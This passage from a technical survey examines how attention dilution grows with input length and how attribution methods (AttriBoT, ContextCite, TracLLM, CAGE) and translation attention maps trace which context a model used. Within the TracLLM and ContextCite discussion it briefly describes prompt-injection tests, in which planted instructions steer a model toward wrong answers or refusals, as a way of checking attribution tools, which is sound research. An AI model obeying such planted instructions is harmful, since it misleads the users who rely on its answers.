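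Gollapudi and colleagues tested the diagnosis by changing the attention. Restricting the later layers to the 256 best-matching documents raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to 18.8%, close to the conventional retriever's. This is stronger evidence than the table, because removing the competition closed most of the gap between the two systems. They saw the same fall in attention share in a second small model. The accuracy of Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model with no training on this task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% over the same range, but nobody outside Google can inspect its attention to see whether dilution is the reason.

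### Keeping attention sharp

One family of remedies widens the gaps between scores as the input grows. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025), which calls dilution "attention fading", multiplies all the scores by $s\log n$, where $s$ is a learned number. The weight from the formula above then becomes roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+n^{1-s\Delta}},$$

which no longer shrinks with length if $s\Delta$ is above 1. With $s=0.43$, the starting value that Gollapudi and colleagues used, an advantage of about 2.3 is enough. Models trained this way from the start coped best with longer inputs, but switching an already trained model also helped to some degree.

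In the document search model, this scaling raised accuracy with 10,000 documents to about 17%. The relevant document's weight in the examined layer rose from 0.0018 to 0.019. Both weights would look nearly blank on a heatmap, although the first comes from a model that almost always fails and the second from one that does nearly as well as the conventional retriever. There is therefore no fixed weight below which a cell can be ignored.

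Veličković and colleagues instead lower the softmax temperature when a head's attention is diffuse, which also sharpens it. They describe the method as ad hoc and still subject to their theorem. On their task of finding the largest item, it raised accuracy only from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. The gains were small because the correct item doesn't always have the highest score in large sets, and sharpening then favours the wrong one, so sharper maps are not necessarily better.

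Another approach is to replace the softmax with a function that can give exact zeros. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, use entmax, which subtracts a threshold from the scores and sets anything below it to zero:

$$a_j=\big[\max\big(0,\ (\alpha-1)z_j-\tau\big)\big]^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

Here $z_j$ is the score, $\alpha>1$ controls how sparse the weights are, and $\tau$ is chosen so that they sum to 1. With $\alpha=2$, a token whose score is 5 higher than all the others gets a weight of exactly 1, whether there are 100 tokens or 10,000. Adding irrelevant tokens with scores below the threshold doesn't change the other tokens' weights.

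With fixed sparsity, the opposite risk is that the function discards tokens that matter, because the range of scores tends to widen as inputs get longer. Vasylenko and colleagues let each head learn how to rescale its scores with length. On a synthetic task of recalling paired items, a model trained on 64 tokens was still 95.3% accurate at 65,000. In language modelling, they report better retrieval at eight times the training length.

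Exact zeros would also make heatmaps easier to interpret. A blank cell in a softmax map still has a small weight, and thousands of small weights can add up to most of the output, as they did in the document search model. With entmax, a blank cell means that the position contributed nothing directly through that head, although information from the word could still arrive through another position. Most existing models use softmax, however, and *TabICLv2* (2026) notes that alternatives need specialised implementations that don't work with FlashAttention.

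Some models instead include a learned constant in the softmax denominator, so that a head can leave part of its weight unassigned rather than put it on a sink token. The unassigned weight is the amount by which each row's sum falls short of 1. The constant did little to counter dilution, raising accuracy in the document search model only from 0.2% to 2.5%.

### A translation model that never learned to focus

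In the document search model, attention became diffuse because the inputs were much longer than those in training. *G-Transformer for Document-level Machine Translation* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes translation models that failed on inputs of a length they had been trained on.

One study split English-German records of the European Parliament into pieces of different lengths and trained a standard six-layer Transformer from scratch on each version. The average BLEU score was 30.5 with pieces of up to 256 tokens and 2.3 with pieces of up to 512. A score of 2.3 means the output has almost nothing in common with the reference translation. Scores fell into two groups rather than declining gradually. Models that had learned to translate scored above 10, and those that hadn't scored below 3.

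To find the cause, Bao and colleagues kept the length at 512 tokens and varied the amount of data. Training failed with 20,000 pieces and succeeded with 40,000. They then compared the entropy of the two models' cross-attention, a measure of how widely the weight spreads. An entropy of $H$ bits corresponds to equal weights on $2^H$ tokens. The failed model had an entropy of 8.14 bits, equivalent to about 280 tokens. The pieces averaged about 320 tokens, so its attention was close to uniform. The successful model had an entropy of about 6 bits, equivalent to 64 tokens, or roughly two sentences.

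Bao and colleagues conclude that the failed model was stuck in a local minimum, a state that small adjustments to the parameters can't improve. The successful model went through the same plateau, with the same high loss on unseen text and the same diffuse attention, but left it after about 13,000 training steps, while the failed model never did. Overfitting alone therefore doesn't explain the failure. Dilution doesn't explain it either, because a score advantage of 6.6 is enough to give one token among 512 a weight of 0.60, and the same architecture's attention did become more focused when it had more data.

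The timing alone can't show whether diffuse attention caused the model's failure to learn or resulted from it. The paper's proposed architecture, G-Transformer, provides better evidence. It numbers the sentences and restricts attention in the lower layers to the sentence with the matching number, while the top two layers also attend to the whole text. On a small collection of TED talks, BLEU rose from 0.76 to 25.84. Restricting attention was therefore enough to make training work, but so was pretraining. An ordinary Transformer that started from the pretrained model BART scored 28.29 on the same talks. The original failure therefore applies to models trained from scratch on limited data, as was common in 2021, and is weak evidence of what length a current pretrained model can handle.

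The failed model's attention map revealed a problem with the model as a whole, which was that the decoder had not learned which source sentence to translate. The map would have been useless for explaining a particular pronoun, because the decoder's attention was not focused.

Entropy is a less reliable sign of focus in models with attention sinks. If a head puts 0.90 of its weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 9,999 others, its entropy is only 1.8 bits, the same as if it attended evenly to three or four tokens. The head looks sharply focused, although its attention to the other tokens is completely diffuse. The entropy calculation therefore needs to exclude the sink, and the sink's share of the weight needs to be reported separately.

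### Maps too large to compute or read

A full attention map has $n^2$ cells, so an input of 10,000 tokens produces 100 million per head, half of them masked in a decoder. Storing the unmasked weights at two bytes each would take about 100 gigabytes for a model with 1,000 heads, and efficient implementations never store the full map. But explaining one output token requires only one row from each head, about 20 megabytes in this case, so computing the relevant weights is manageable if someone has already chosen which output to explain.

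Attention maps are harder to read for longer inputs. On a screen 2,000 pixels wide, each pixel in the map of a 10,000-token input would have to represent five tokens. If one of the five has a weight of 0.15 and the others have almost none, averaging them gives a pixel value of about 0.03. A focused head then looks diffuse, and the reader may mistake this effect of the display for a property of the model.

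One solution is to add up the token weights within each sentence or document, as AT2 does, but sums favour long passages. If 10,000 tokens have equal weights, a passage of 1,000 tokens gets 0.10 without standing out. A sentence of 20 tokens with a total of 0.05 has 25 times its equal share, yet its heatmap cell is only half as dark as the long passage's. Dividing by length corrects this but hides one important word in a long passage, because its weight is averaged with the rest.

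Gollapudi and colleagues ranked each document by the highest pre-softmax score among its tokens. This avoids penalising long documents for their irrelevant words, but it hides dilution because the scores are taken before the softmax divides by the total. A document could therefore rank first and still supply only a tiny part of the output.

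## What longer inputs do to attribution maps

A longer input doesn't automatically shrink attribution scores, because they come from the output rather than from a softmax over the input. But longer inputs take more computation to attribute, and they contain more irrelevant tokens that could score highly.

### What removal costs

Scoring each of 100,000 tokens by removal takes 100,000 extra runs of the model, each on an input almost as long as the original. Removing blocks of 100 tokens takes only 1,000 extra runs but gives only one score per block. If the block containing "her report" scores highly, the map can't show whether "her", "report" or another token in the block was responsible.

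Each run also takes longer on a longer input. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, estimate the number of arithmetic operations needed to remove each piece of a text in turn as

$$2PT|C|(|C|-1),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in the model, $T$ the number of tokens in a piece and $|C|$ the number of pieces. Doubling the length of the text therefore roughly quadruples the cost. The formula leaves out the computation of attention scores, which also grows with the square of the input length, so it understates the cost for very long inputs.

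### More tokens, more false alarms

Suppose the scores of irrelevant tokens follow a normal distribution, and a reader treats any score more than two standard deviations above their mean as important. About 2.3% of irrelevant tokens will pass this threshold by chance. That is roughly 1 token in a text of 50 tokens, but 2,300 in a text of 100,000. If the answer depends on five tokens, the reader of the longer text has to find them among more than 2,000 false alarms, even though each score is as accurate as in the shorter text.

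Looking only at the highest scores doesn't solve this. A relevant token that scores three standard deviations above the mean would usually rank first among 50 tokens, but among 100,000 tokens, about 135 irrelevant ones would outrank it.

The threshold therefore has to rise with the number of scores. To decide which pieces of a text count as important, Liu and colleagues use a statistical test for outliers that does this. It measures how many standard deviations $s$ separate the highest score from the mean $\bar Y$,

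$$G=\frac{\max_i Y_i-\bar Y}{s},$$

and compares $G$ with a critical value that depends on the number of scores. If $G$ is larger, the score counts as an outlier, and the test repeats without it. At their significance level of 5%, the critical value is about 3.1 for 50 scores and 5.0 for 100,000. A score four standard deviations above the mean would count as important in the short text but not in the long one, so the test prevents false alarms at the price of missing tokens with a moderate influence. It also assumes that irrelevant scores are roughly normal, and if extreme values are more common than that, many false alarms will still get through. Scoring sentences or passages instead of tokens reduces the problem because there are fewer scores to compare.

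### Random removals and a sparse model

ContextCite, the regression that served as a benchmark for AT2, can use fewer runs than there are pieces of text. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, split the text into sentences and remove each one with probability one half, as in the training of AT2. They record the probability $p_i$ of the original statement in each of $n$ runs and fit a sparse linear model (LASSO), which amounts to solving

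$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-b-\sum_j w_jv_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|.$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is 1 if sentence $j$ was present in run $i$ and 0 otherwise, $b$ is a constant, and $w_j$ is the sentence's attribution score. The last term penalises large scores and sets many to exactly zero. Assuming that many scores are zero is reasonable because most statements in their data depended on only a few sentences.

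An ordinary regression would need at least as many runs as there are sentences. With a sparse model, the number of runs grows roughly as $k\log d$, where $d$ is the number of sentences and $k$ is the number that matter. If $k$ stays the same, going from 100 sentences to 10,000 only doubles the number of runs. But each run is 100 times as long, so the total text to process grows 200-fold.

The ContextCite tests used contexts of up to 8,192 tokens. The longest were Wikipedia articles, averaging 166 sentences, with a maximum of 872. With 32 runs, each with parts of the context removed, ContextCite matched or beat average attention, gradient size, semantic similarity and leave-one-out on both models tested, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The runs take about 32 times as much compute as generating the response, but they can happen in parallel and be reused to explain every statement in the response.

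Scoring sentences takes less computation than scoring words, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that sentence scores also predicted the effects of random removals better. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do.

Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. Consider the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. This is a serious problem for anyone studying coreference, because removing an antecedent may give the pronoun a new one instead of leaving it unresolved.

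Repetition also causes trouble, and long documents have more room for it. If five sentences state the same fact, only 1 in 32 random removals, on average, takes out all five, so 32 runs may include just one in which the statement has lost its support. Users can partly check for such failures by keeping a few removals out of the regression and testing whether the scores predict their effects.

### Cheaper leave-one-out

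AttriBoT computes leave-one-out attribution faster without changing its definition. It first caches keys and values. In a decoder, these don't depend on later tokens, so removing the fortieth sentence leaves everything computed for the first 39 unchanged. Caching halves the arithmetic in theory and made the computation about 1.6 times as fast in practice.

The second shortcut measures the effect of removing whole paragraphs, then scores only the sentences in the few paragraphs whose removal matters most. In Llama-3.1-70B, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one by one.

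The third uses a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's answer. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion model, and scores from a 1-billion model correlated at 0.88. Alternatively, the small model can select candidates for the large model to rescore. The ten sentences that the 8-billion model ranked highest included 85% of those that the large model's exact scores marked as outliers.

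Together, these shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out, and 30 times as fast as generating the response. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by how well the approximate ranking recovered the outliers in the exact scores. On Llama, AttriBoT was more accurate than ContextCite, gradients and attention with similar compute. On Qwen2.5-72B, total attention weight was competitive, scoring about 10 points higher than it had on Llama. This is further evidence that the reliability of averaged attention varies between models.

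The test texts averaged only 1,249 to 4,116 tokens. Liu and colleagues cut Wikipedia articles to ten paragraphs and left out papers with 60 or more, because computing exact scores for longer texts was impractical. The approximations are therefore untested on the longer texts for which they are most needed. With a fixed paragraph size and a given small model, the approximations also reduce computation only by a constant factor, so a text ten times as long still takes about 100 times as much computation.

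A small model may also have learned fewer facts than the large one and depend more on the text, which could change the ranking, as fine-tuning did for Trinh and colleagues. The high correlations on HotpotQA suggest that this mattered little there, but it could matter more for texts whose content the large model has learned well.

### Searching through ever smaller blocks

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) avoids scoring most of the text in detail. It divides the text into halves, quarters and so on until there are more than $K$ groups, where $K$ is the number of passages to find. It then scores each group, keeps the best $K$, halves those and repeats until each group is a single passage. With 200 passages and $K=5$, the search starts with eight groups of 25 and takes six rounds.

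The scores usually come from Shapley values, estimated by adding the groups in several random orders. Because the groups shrink by half each round, the total text to process grows linearly with input length, rather than quadratically as with ordinary Shapley values. The search never returns to discarded groups, so it can miss a relevant passage if the group containing it scores badly in an early round.

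To reduce this risk, Wang and colleagues average only the largest 20% of the contributions a group makes across the random orders. Suppose the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie" depends on "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". Whichever statement comes first contributes little and the second completes the inference, so a plain average understates both. Wang and colleagues also run the search with several scoring methods and take each passage's highest score.

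The search provably finds the responsible passages in two idealised cases: when the model gives the output if and only if all of them are present, and when it does so if and only if at least one is. Both proofs require $K$ to be at least the number of responsible passages. Real outputs often lie between these cases, since a passage may make an answer more likely without deciding it.

For the main test, Wang and colleagues planted an instruction at five random places in a long document, telling the model, Llama-3.1-8B, to give a certain wrong answer. They split the document into 100-word passages and checked whether each method found the passages with planted text. The documents averaged 11,214 words for MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts), 10,614 for QMSum (meeting transcripts) and 18,409 for NarrativeQA (stories). The table gives precision, the share of selected passages that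 contained planted text, and the time per document.

| Method | Precision, MuSiQue | Precision, QMSum | Precision, NarrativeQA | Seconds, QMSum | Seconds, NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 6.6 | 10.8 |
| Model cites its own sources | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 181.5 | 464.4 |
| Shapley values, five orders | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 417.9 | 1,043.2 |
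| ContextCite, 500 removals | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 362.4 | 648.3 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 358.8 | 644.7 |

TracLLM was the most accurate, but running the model on each passage alone did almost as well with about 1% of the computation. This method works here because each planted instruction is enough to produce the wrong answer. It would fail on the example with Alice and Charlie, where neither statement supports the answer alone. The test therefore doesn't show how well TracLLM finds passages that matter only together, and finding them is the main reason to use a search that takes more computation.

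Leave-one-out did badly for the same reason, since removing one copy leaves four others in the document. The poor result for gradients is also limited to this version of the method, which adds up the sizes of the gradients in each passage and so measures sensitivity instead of contribution.

Planting text gives researchers a known answer to check against, but the planted text isn't always what the model responded to. In one ContextCite test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted an attack into an article about a town in New York to make the model refuse to summarise it. ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. They list this as a failure but also found that the model refused to discuss that subject even without the attack, so the map may have been right.

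Trinh and colleagues compared TracLLM, ContextCite and AttriBoT, none of which they developed, but used contexts of only six passages. In Llama-3-8B before fine-tuning, keeping only the passage TracLLM ranked highest preserved 50% of the accuracy gained from the context, and removing that passage lost 75%. Both figures were 38% for ContextCite, and they were 25% and 38% for AttriBoT. But removing TracLLM's top three passages lost only 38%, half as much as removing the first alone, so these percentages are probably too noisy to rank the methods.

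Newer methods try to avoid repeated removals. AT2 does this with learned weights on attention heads, and *AttnTrace* (2025), which also uses attention weights, reports significantly better results than earlier methods. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a separate network to score the prompt's sentences in one pass, without running the model that wrote the response. This makes the method fast, but the network learns which prompt and response sentences go together, and a sentence can fit a response well even if the model didn't use it. Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal.

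### When the model itself fails on longer inputs

The comparisons above can't isolate the effect of length on map quality, because the datasets differ in task as well as length. In the TracLLM test, NarrativeQA documents were 1.7 times as long as QMSum documents. The search took 1.8 times as long on them and leave-one-out took 2.6 times as long, which roughly fits the predicted growth in computation. A better test of length's effect would keep the question and evidence the same, add varying amounts of irrelevant text, and check both the map and the answer at each length.

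An experiment with a much simpler task shows why the answer also needs checking. Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, fine-tuned small language models to read a row of bits and write the running parity, which is 1 when the number of ones so far is odd. For the input 1 0 1, the correct output is 1 1 0. At each step, the model needs only the current bit and its own previous output, so a map of a correct computation should show two diagonal lines.

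The models were trained on rows of 10 to 20 bits. On a row of 40, the gradient-times-input map became scrambled after the twentieth output. The model no longer found the right bit there, so a map with two clean diagonals would have been wrong. Someone who saw only the map might mistakenly conclude that the attribution method breaks down on longer inputs.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then put a random word before each bit and repeated it before the corresponding output, which let the model find the bit by matching the words. Models trained this way solved rows of up to 60 bits, and the map for 40 bits was nearly perfect. The added words made the input about twice as long, so length alone can't explain the scrambled map. Extra tokens didn't help by themselves, since the models failed again when the same symbol preceded every bit or when the words in the input and output didn't match.

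A disorderly map on a long input is evidence against the attribution method only after someone has checked that the model can do the task at that length. One correct answer isn't enough to show this, because a model that guesses on a parity task is right half the time.

### When the answer depends on the model's own text

Long outputs add a difficulty that would remain even if every input token were scored perfectly. Suppose a model reads that someone was born in 1990 and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that ContextCite may find no source for the second sentence. ContextCite removes parts of the input but leaves the first output sentence in place, so the model can still work out the age without the original passage. This is much more common with models that write long reasoning before they answer. AT2 can attribute the answer to the reasoning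 instead, but that doesn't show which parts of the prompt the reasoning came from.

In December 2025, Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, proposed a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) that follows these indirect connections. It uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on the sentences generated before it. If $T_{ij}$ is the score of sentence $j$ for generated sentence $i$, CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1:

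$$A_{ij}=\frac{\max(0,T_{ij})}{\sum_k\max(0,T_{ik})}.$$

It then adds up the influence along all paths:

$$Y=A(I-A)^{-1}=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots$$

The first term measures direct influence, the second measures influence that passes through one generated sentence, the third through two, and so on. The series ends because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones.

Suppose the prompt gives the year of birth in one sentence and the current year in another. The generated sentence "He was born in 1990" gets 0.9 of its influence from the first and 0.1 from the second. The next generated sentence, "He is 34 years old", gets 0.1 directly from the year of birth, 0.3 directly from the current year and 0.6 from the generated sentence before it. CAGE gives the year of birth a score of $0.1+0.6\times0.9=0.64$ and the current year $0.3+0.6\times0.1=0.36$. Counting only direct influence would rank the current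 year first.

CAGE applies the idea of attention rollout to successive sentences instead of layers, and it makes similar assumptions. If the first generated sentence had been "Mr Diaz, a dentist from Lyon, was born in 1990", CAGE would pass credit to the prompt sentences about his job and home, although only the year matters for his age. Because every row sums to 1, a sentence that the model wrote mostly from what it learned in training still passes all its credit back to the prompt. Walker and Ewetz discard negative scores because carrying them through the graph makes the totals unstable, so CAGE can't show that a passage counted against the answer. They describe CAGE as a simplified account of influence, not a description of the model's internal computation.

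The CAGE paper tested the method on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three datasets that required the models to combine information and write out intermediate steps. For five attribution methods, it compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up only direct influence. It measured how well the scores covered the prompt sentences known to be relevant and how faithful the scores were. It reported improvements of up to 134%, with average improvements of up to 40%.

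They designed the evaluation themselves, and the percentages are relative, so a large gain may start from a low score. They also didn't compare CAGE with methods such as ContextCite or AT2. A more direct check would be to remove a prompt sentence and let the model write its reasoning again from the start. If the answer changes more often than it does between repeated runs on the full prompt, it depended on that sentence, directly or through the reasoning.

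## Whether maps find the antecedents of pronouns in translation

Researchers can check whether a map highlights a pronoun's antecedent and, separately, whether the translation depends on that antecedent. The most favourable results come from Voita and colleagues' 2018 English-Russian model, in which the previous sentence could influence the translation only through a single attention layer.

### A single route from the context

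The model's encoder has six layers. The current sentence and the previous one pass separately through the first five, which share parameters between the two sentences, and a marker at the start of the previous sentence distinguishes it from the current one. In the sixth layer, each word of the current sentence also attends to the previous sentence. The decoder receives no earlier Russian text, so the model has to infer a noun's gender from the English word alone.

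Voita and colleagues trained the model on 2 million examples from subtitles. A version without context scored 29.46 BLEU, and adding the previous sentence raised the score to 30.14. When they gave the trained model a random sentence instead, its score fell to 29.69, so about two thirds of the gain depended on having the right sentence.

The gain was larger where context should matter. BLEU rose from 23.9 to 26.1 for sentences in which "it" referred to a noun in the previous sentence. The improvement was 4.8 points when the reference translation had a feminine pronoun but only 0.3 for a masculine one, because the model without context tended to choose the masculine anyway. These results are good evidence that the model obtained gender information from the context, and they don't rely on any map.

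In the attention map of the context layer, most of the weight went to the markers at the start and end of the previous sentence. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model attended to these markers when it needed no information from the context. Researchers later explained attention sinks in a similar way. Voita and colleagues therefore excluded the markers and punctuation and counted only the weight on words. This assumes that the markers carried no useful information, but their vectors had passed through several encoder layers and could have contained information from the whole sentence.

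Attention to context words was highest for the source word "it", averaging 0.38, followed by "yours" at 0.34. Both are ambiguous in Russian, but "yes", "yeah" and "well" were also in the top ten. These three usually open short sentences, where attention to context was disproportionately high. The improvement in BLEU was not disproportionately high in short sentences, so the amount of attention to context is a poor guide to how much the context helps.

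*Which Tokens Need Context?* (Appicharla, Gain and colleagues, 2026) looked for context-dependent words without using a translation model's maps. It ran an automatic word aligner on human translations and counted how many target words were linked to each source word, with and without the previous sentence. For German-English pronouns, adding the previous sentence moved some links to the context and reduced this number by 13.4%, more than for any other kind of function word. But adding a random sentence also reduced it by 8.5%, so well over half of the reduction occurred even with irrelevant context, probably because the aligner links similar words wherever they appear.

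### How often attention found the antecedent

Voita and colleagues checked whether the context word with the largest attention weight belonged to the pronoun's antecedent. They first identified antecedents with CoreNLP, a program that detects coreference automatically. For "it", the word matched CoreNLP's antecedent in 69% of cases. Always choosing the last noun did slightly better, at 72%. Most of these context sentences had only one noun, so choosing any noun was usually right. The next table covers sentences with more than one noun.

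| Word chosen as the antecedent | "it" | "you" | "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with the highest attention | 58% | 67% | 62% |
| Last noun | 52% | 29% | 35% |
| First noun | 36% | 63% | 56% |
| Random noun | 40% | 42% | 39% |

Attention beat the best simple rule for each pronoun, but only by 4 to 6 percentage points. Since CoreNLP makes mistakes, Voita and colleagues also asked people to mark the antecedent in 500 of the examples with "it". The annotators found one in the previous sentence in 79% of the examples. Attention picked the right antecedent in 72% of these cases, compared with 54% for the last noun and 77% for CoreNLP. The comparison favours CoreNLP, because the sample included only examples where it had already linked "it" to a noun in the context. Attention and CoreNLP were both wrong in 4% of cases, so they mostly failed on different sentences.

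The 72% measures only how words rank once markers and punctuation are excluded. A row with 0.95 on a marker and 0.03 on the antecedent counts as a success, just like a row with 0.80 on the antecedent. Information about the antecedent could also have reached the layer through a neighbouring word's vector. Voita and colleagues didn't test whether the Russian pronoun changed when the antecedent was replaced with a noun of another gender, or compare translation quality between cases where attention was right and wrong. Their map is clearly plausible. The gains for feminine pronouns make it likely that the map is also fairly faithful, but don't establish this for any particular sentence.

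### Concatenation opens more routes

In a concatenation model, information about the antecedent can reach the pronoun in several ways. In the subtitle example, the encoder can move information from "report" to "it", and the decoder can then get that information by attending to "it". The decoder can also attend directly to "report" or, in the earlier French sentence, to *rapport*. Information can pass through other words too, such as *son*, and each step can happen in a different layer.

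Suppose that in one encoder layer "it" places 0.60 of its attention weight on "report", and that the decoder places 0.50 on "it" and 0.05 on "report" when predicting the French pronoun. Multiplying the weights, as attention rollout does, adds another 0.30 for "report" through "it". Someone who looked only at the cross-attention map would see the direct weight of 0.05 and conclude that the model had nearly ignored the antecedent.

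A model might also combine the two languages, using the English text to find the right noun and the French text to find its gender.

For language models that process both languages as one sequence, Maka and colleagues list ten direct links that could help a model choose a word that depends on context. Four run from the English pronoun to its English antecedent. The other six run from the position that predicts the translated pronoun, with two each to the English antecedent, the English pronoun and the translated antecedent. Each link has several versions because information about a word can be at the position that predicts it or at the position that takes it as input. Any of these links can occur in any head of any layer, so a single pronoun has thousands of relevant cells. Strong average attention on one of them does not necessarily mean that the model's accuracy depends on it.

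### What translators marked and where the model attended

Yin and colleagues collected the human annotations behind the subtitle example. They asked 20 professional translators to choose between two French translations that differed in the pronoun, and to highlight the words that helped them decide. The dataset, SCAT (Supporting Context for Ambiguous Translations), has about 14,000 annotated examples. The translators saw different amounts of context, which let the researchers measure how much they needed.

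| Context shown | Correct pronoun | "Not at all" confident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 27.0% |
| Previous English sentence | 90.6% | 13.2% |
| Previous French sentence | 93.0% | 9.2% |
| Both previous sentences | 93.6% | 6.7% |
| Five previous sentences in each language | 95.9% | 2.8% |

The French sentence helped the translators more than the English one, and they highlighted French antecedents about three times as often as English ones. They agreed on the answer in 91% of cases but agreed less on which words had helped. The average F1 between two translators' highlights was 0.52, about the same as if each had highlighted two words and they shared one. An attention map can therefore differ considerably from one translator's highlights and still be as sensible as another translator's.

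Yin and colleagues then trained a Transformer on 16 million subtitle examples, with the five previous sentences in both languages joined to the current one. For 1,000 examples from SCAT, they added up the attention from the ambiguous pronoun to the marked words. They also counted how many words one would have to check before finding a marked one, starting with the word that received the most attention. The scores below are the best from any head in any layer.

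| Kind of attention | Weight on marked words | Words to check |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, for comparison | 0.04 | 12.6 |
| Encoder self-attention | 0.61 | 8.5 |
| Decoder cross-attention | 0.13 | 11.3 |
| Decoder self-attention | 0.10 | 13.5 |

The best encoder head must put almost all its weight on the marked words in some examples and very little in others. If it put 0.61 on one or two marked words in every example, it would usually rank a marked word first or second, and a reader would not have to check 8.5 words. Its average weight of 0.61 is therefore a poor guide to whether the map for a particular pronoun is any good.

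The decoder's attention matched the marks much less closely. No decoder self-attention head ranked the marked words better than equal weights did, although this kind of attention could link the new pronoun directly to *rapport*. The model's attention therefore favoured the English context, while the translators relied more on the French.

### Masking the words that translators marked

The marks show which words helped people choose. To test whether the model needed the same words, Yin and colleagues masked them and measured how often the model still gave the correct translation the higher probability. Accuracy fell from 82.5% to 75.1%. When they masked each context word with a probability of 10%, accuracy fell almost as much, to 76.0%.

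The best encoder head gave most of its weight to words that translators considered relevant, so its map was plausible. But masking these words did little more damage than masking random ones, which suggests that the map was not faithful and that the model depended on these words less than the map indicated. Yin and colleagues conclude that the model did not use the relevant context.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the two tests probably masked different numbers of words. With equal attention weights, the marked words received 0.04 of the total, so they made up about 4% of the tokens. Random masking at 10% would then have removed more than twice as many words, and each marked word mattered more on average than a random one. The translators also had instructions to mark only the most important words when several would have been enough, so the model could still find the gender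 elsewhere. For example, if a translator marked only *rapport*, *son* remained visible.

Even so, the marked words account for less than half of what the context contributed. Masking the entire context reduced accuracy by 17.2 points, to 65.3%, while masking just the marked words reduced it by 7.4 points. A map that highlights only the marked words therefore leaves out much of what the model used.

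### Training attention on the marked words

Yin and colleagues next trained models to attend to the marked words, by adding a penalty to the usual translation loss $\mathcal{L}$. In outline, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}'=\mathcal{L}+\lambda\,\text{KL}(h\,\|\,a),\qquad \text{KL}(h\,\|\,a)=-\log k-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in M}\log a_j.$$

Here $M$ is the set of $k$ marked words, $h$ gives each of them a weight of $1/k$, $a_j$ is the model's attention from the pronoun to word $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the marked words share all the attention equally, and it grows as attention to any of them approaches zero. Pruthi and colleagues had used a penalty to do the opposite, moving attention away from words their models needed.

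One model received this training from the start, and another received it only after ordinary translation training. The table compares both models with the original. The accuracy figures are for choosing between two translations, so guessing would give about 50%.

| Measure | Original model | Attention training from the start | Attention training added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on marked words, encoder | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
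| Weight on marked words, cross-attention | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Weight on marked words, decoder self-attention | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy with full context | 82.5% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy, marked words masked | 75.1% | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| Accuracy, random words masked | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Accuracy, English context masked | 65.5% | 67.3% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy, French context masked | 70.6% | 75.3% | 67.6% |
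| Accuracy, all context masked | 65.3% | 67.1% | 68.7% |

Masking the marked words now lowered accuracy far more than masking random ones, especially in the model that received the attention training later. That model's accuracy fell by 31.7 points when the marked words were masked and by 6.3 points when random words were masked. Attention to the marked words is therefore a much better sign of dependence in this model than in the original. A reader would have concluded the opposite from the encoder figures alone, because the best encoder head put less weight on the marked words after the training.

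The training also changed attention that it did not directly target. Yin and colleagues give two different accounts of which attention they trained in the later model, but its scores match those of a version in which they trained only decoder self-attention. If they trained the later model the same way, the largest of these indirect changes was in cross-attention, where the weight on marked words rose from 0.13 to 0.63.

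Without the marked words, the later model scored 55.0%, lower than the 68.7% it scored with no context. Yin and colleagues suggest that the remaining, irrelevant context misled it. A model that relies on the right words can thus be more fragile when those words are missing.

Relying more on the marked words made the models only modestly more accurate. On 4,015 other pronoun examples, accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.1% for the model trained this way from the start and to 90.6% for the model trained this way later. The improvement was clearer when the models wrote their own translations. The F1 score for ambiguous pronouns rose from 0.36 to 0.42 and 0.48, although BLEU fell in the later model. In the subtitle example, a model with attention training correctly wrote *il* and gave its largest weight to "report". The training did not significantly improve the choice between meanings of a word,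 so its benefits may be limited to the kind of problem the translators annotated.

### The antecedent's share of an attribution map

Attribution methods can combine the routes that attention maps show separately. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (Mohammed and Niculae, 2024) uses ALTI+, which follows contributions through all the layers, to calculate how much of a pronoun's attribution goes to its antecedents in both languages.

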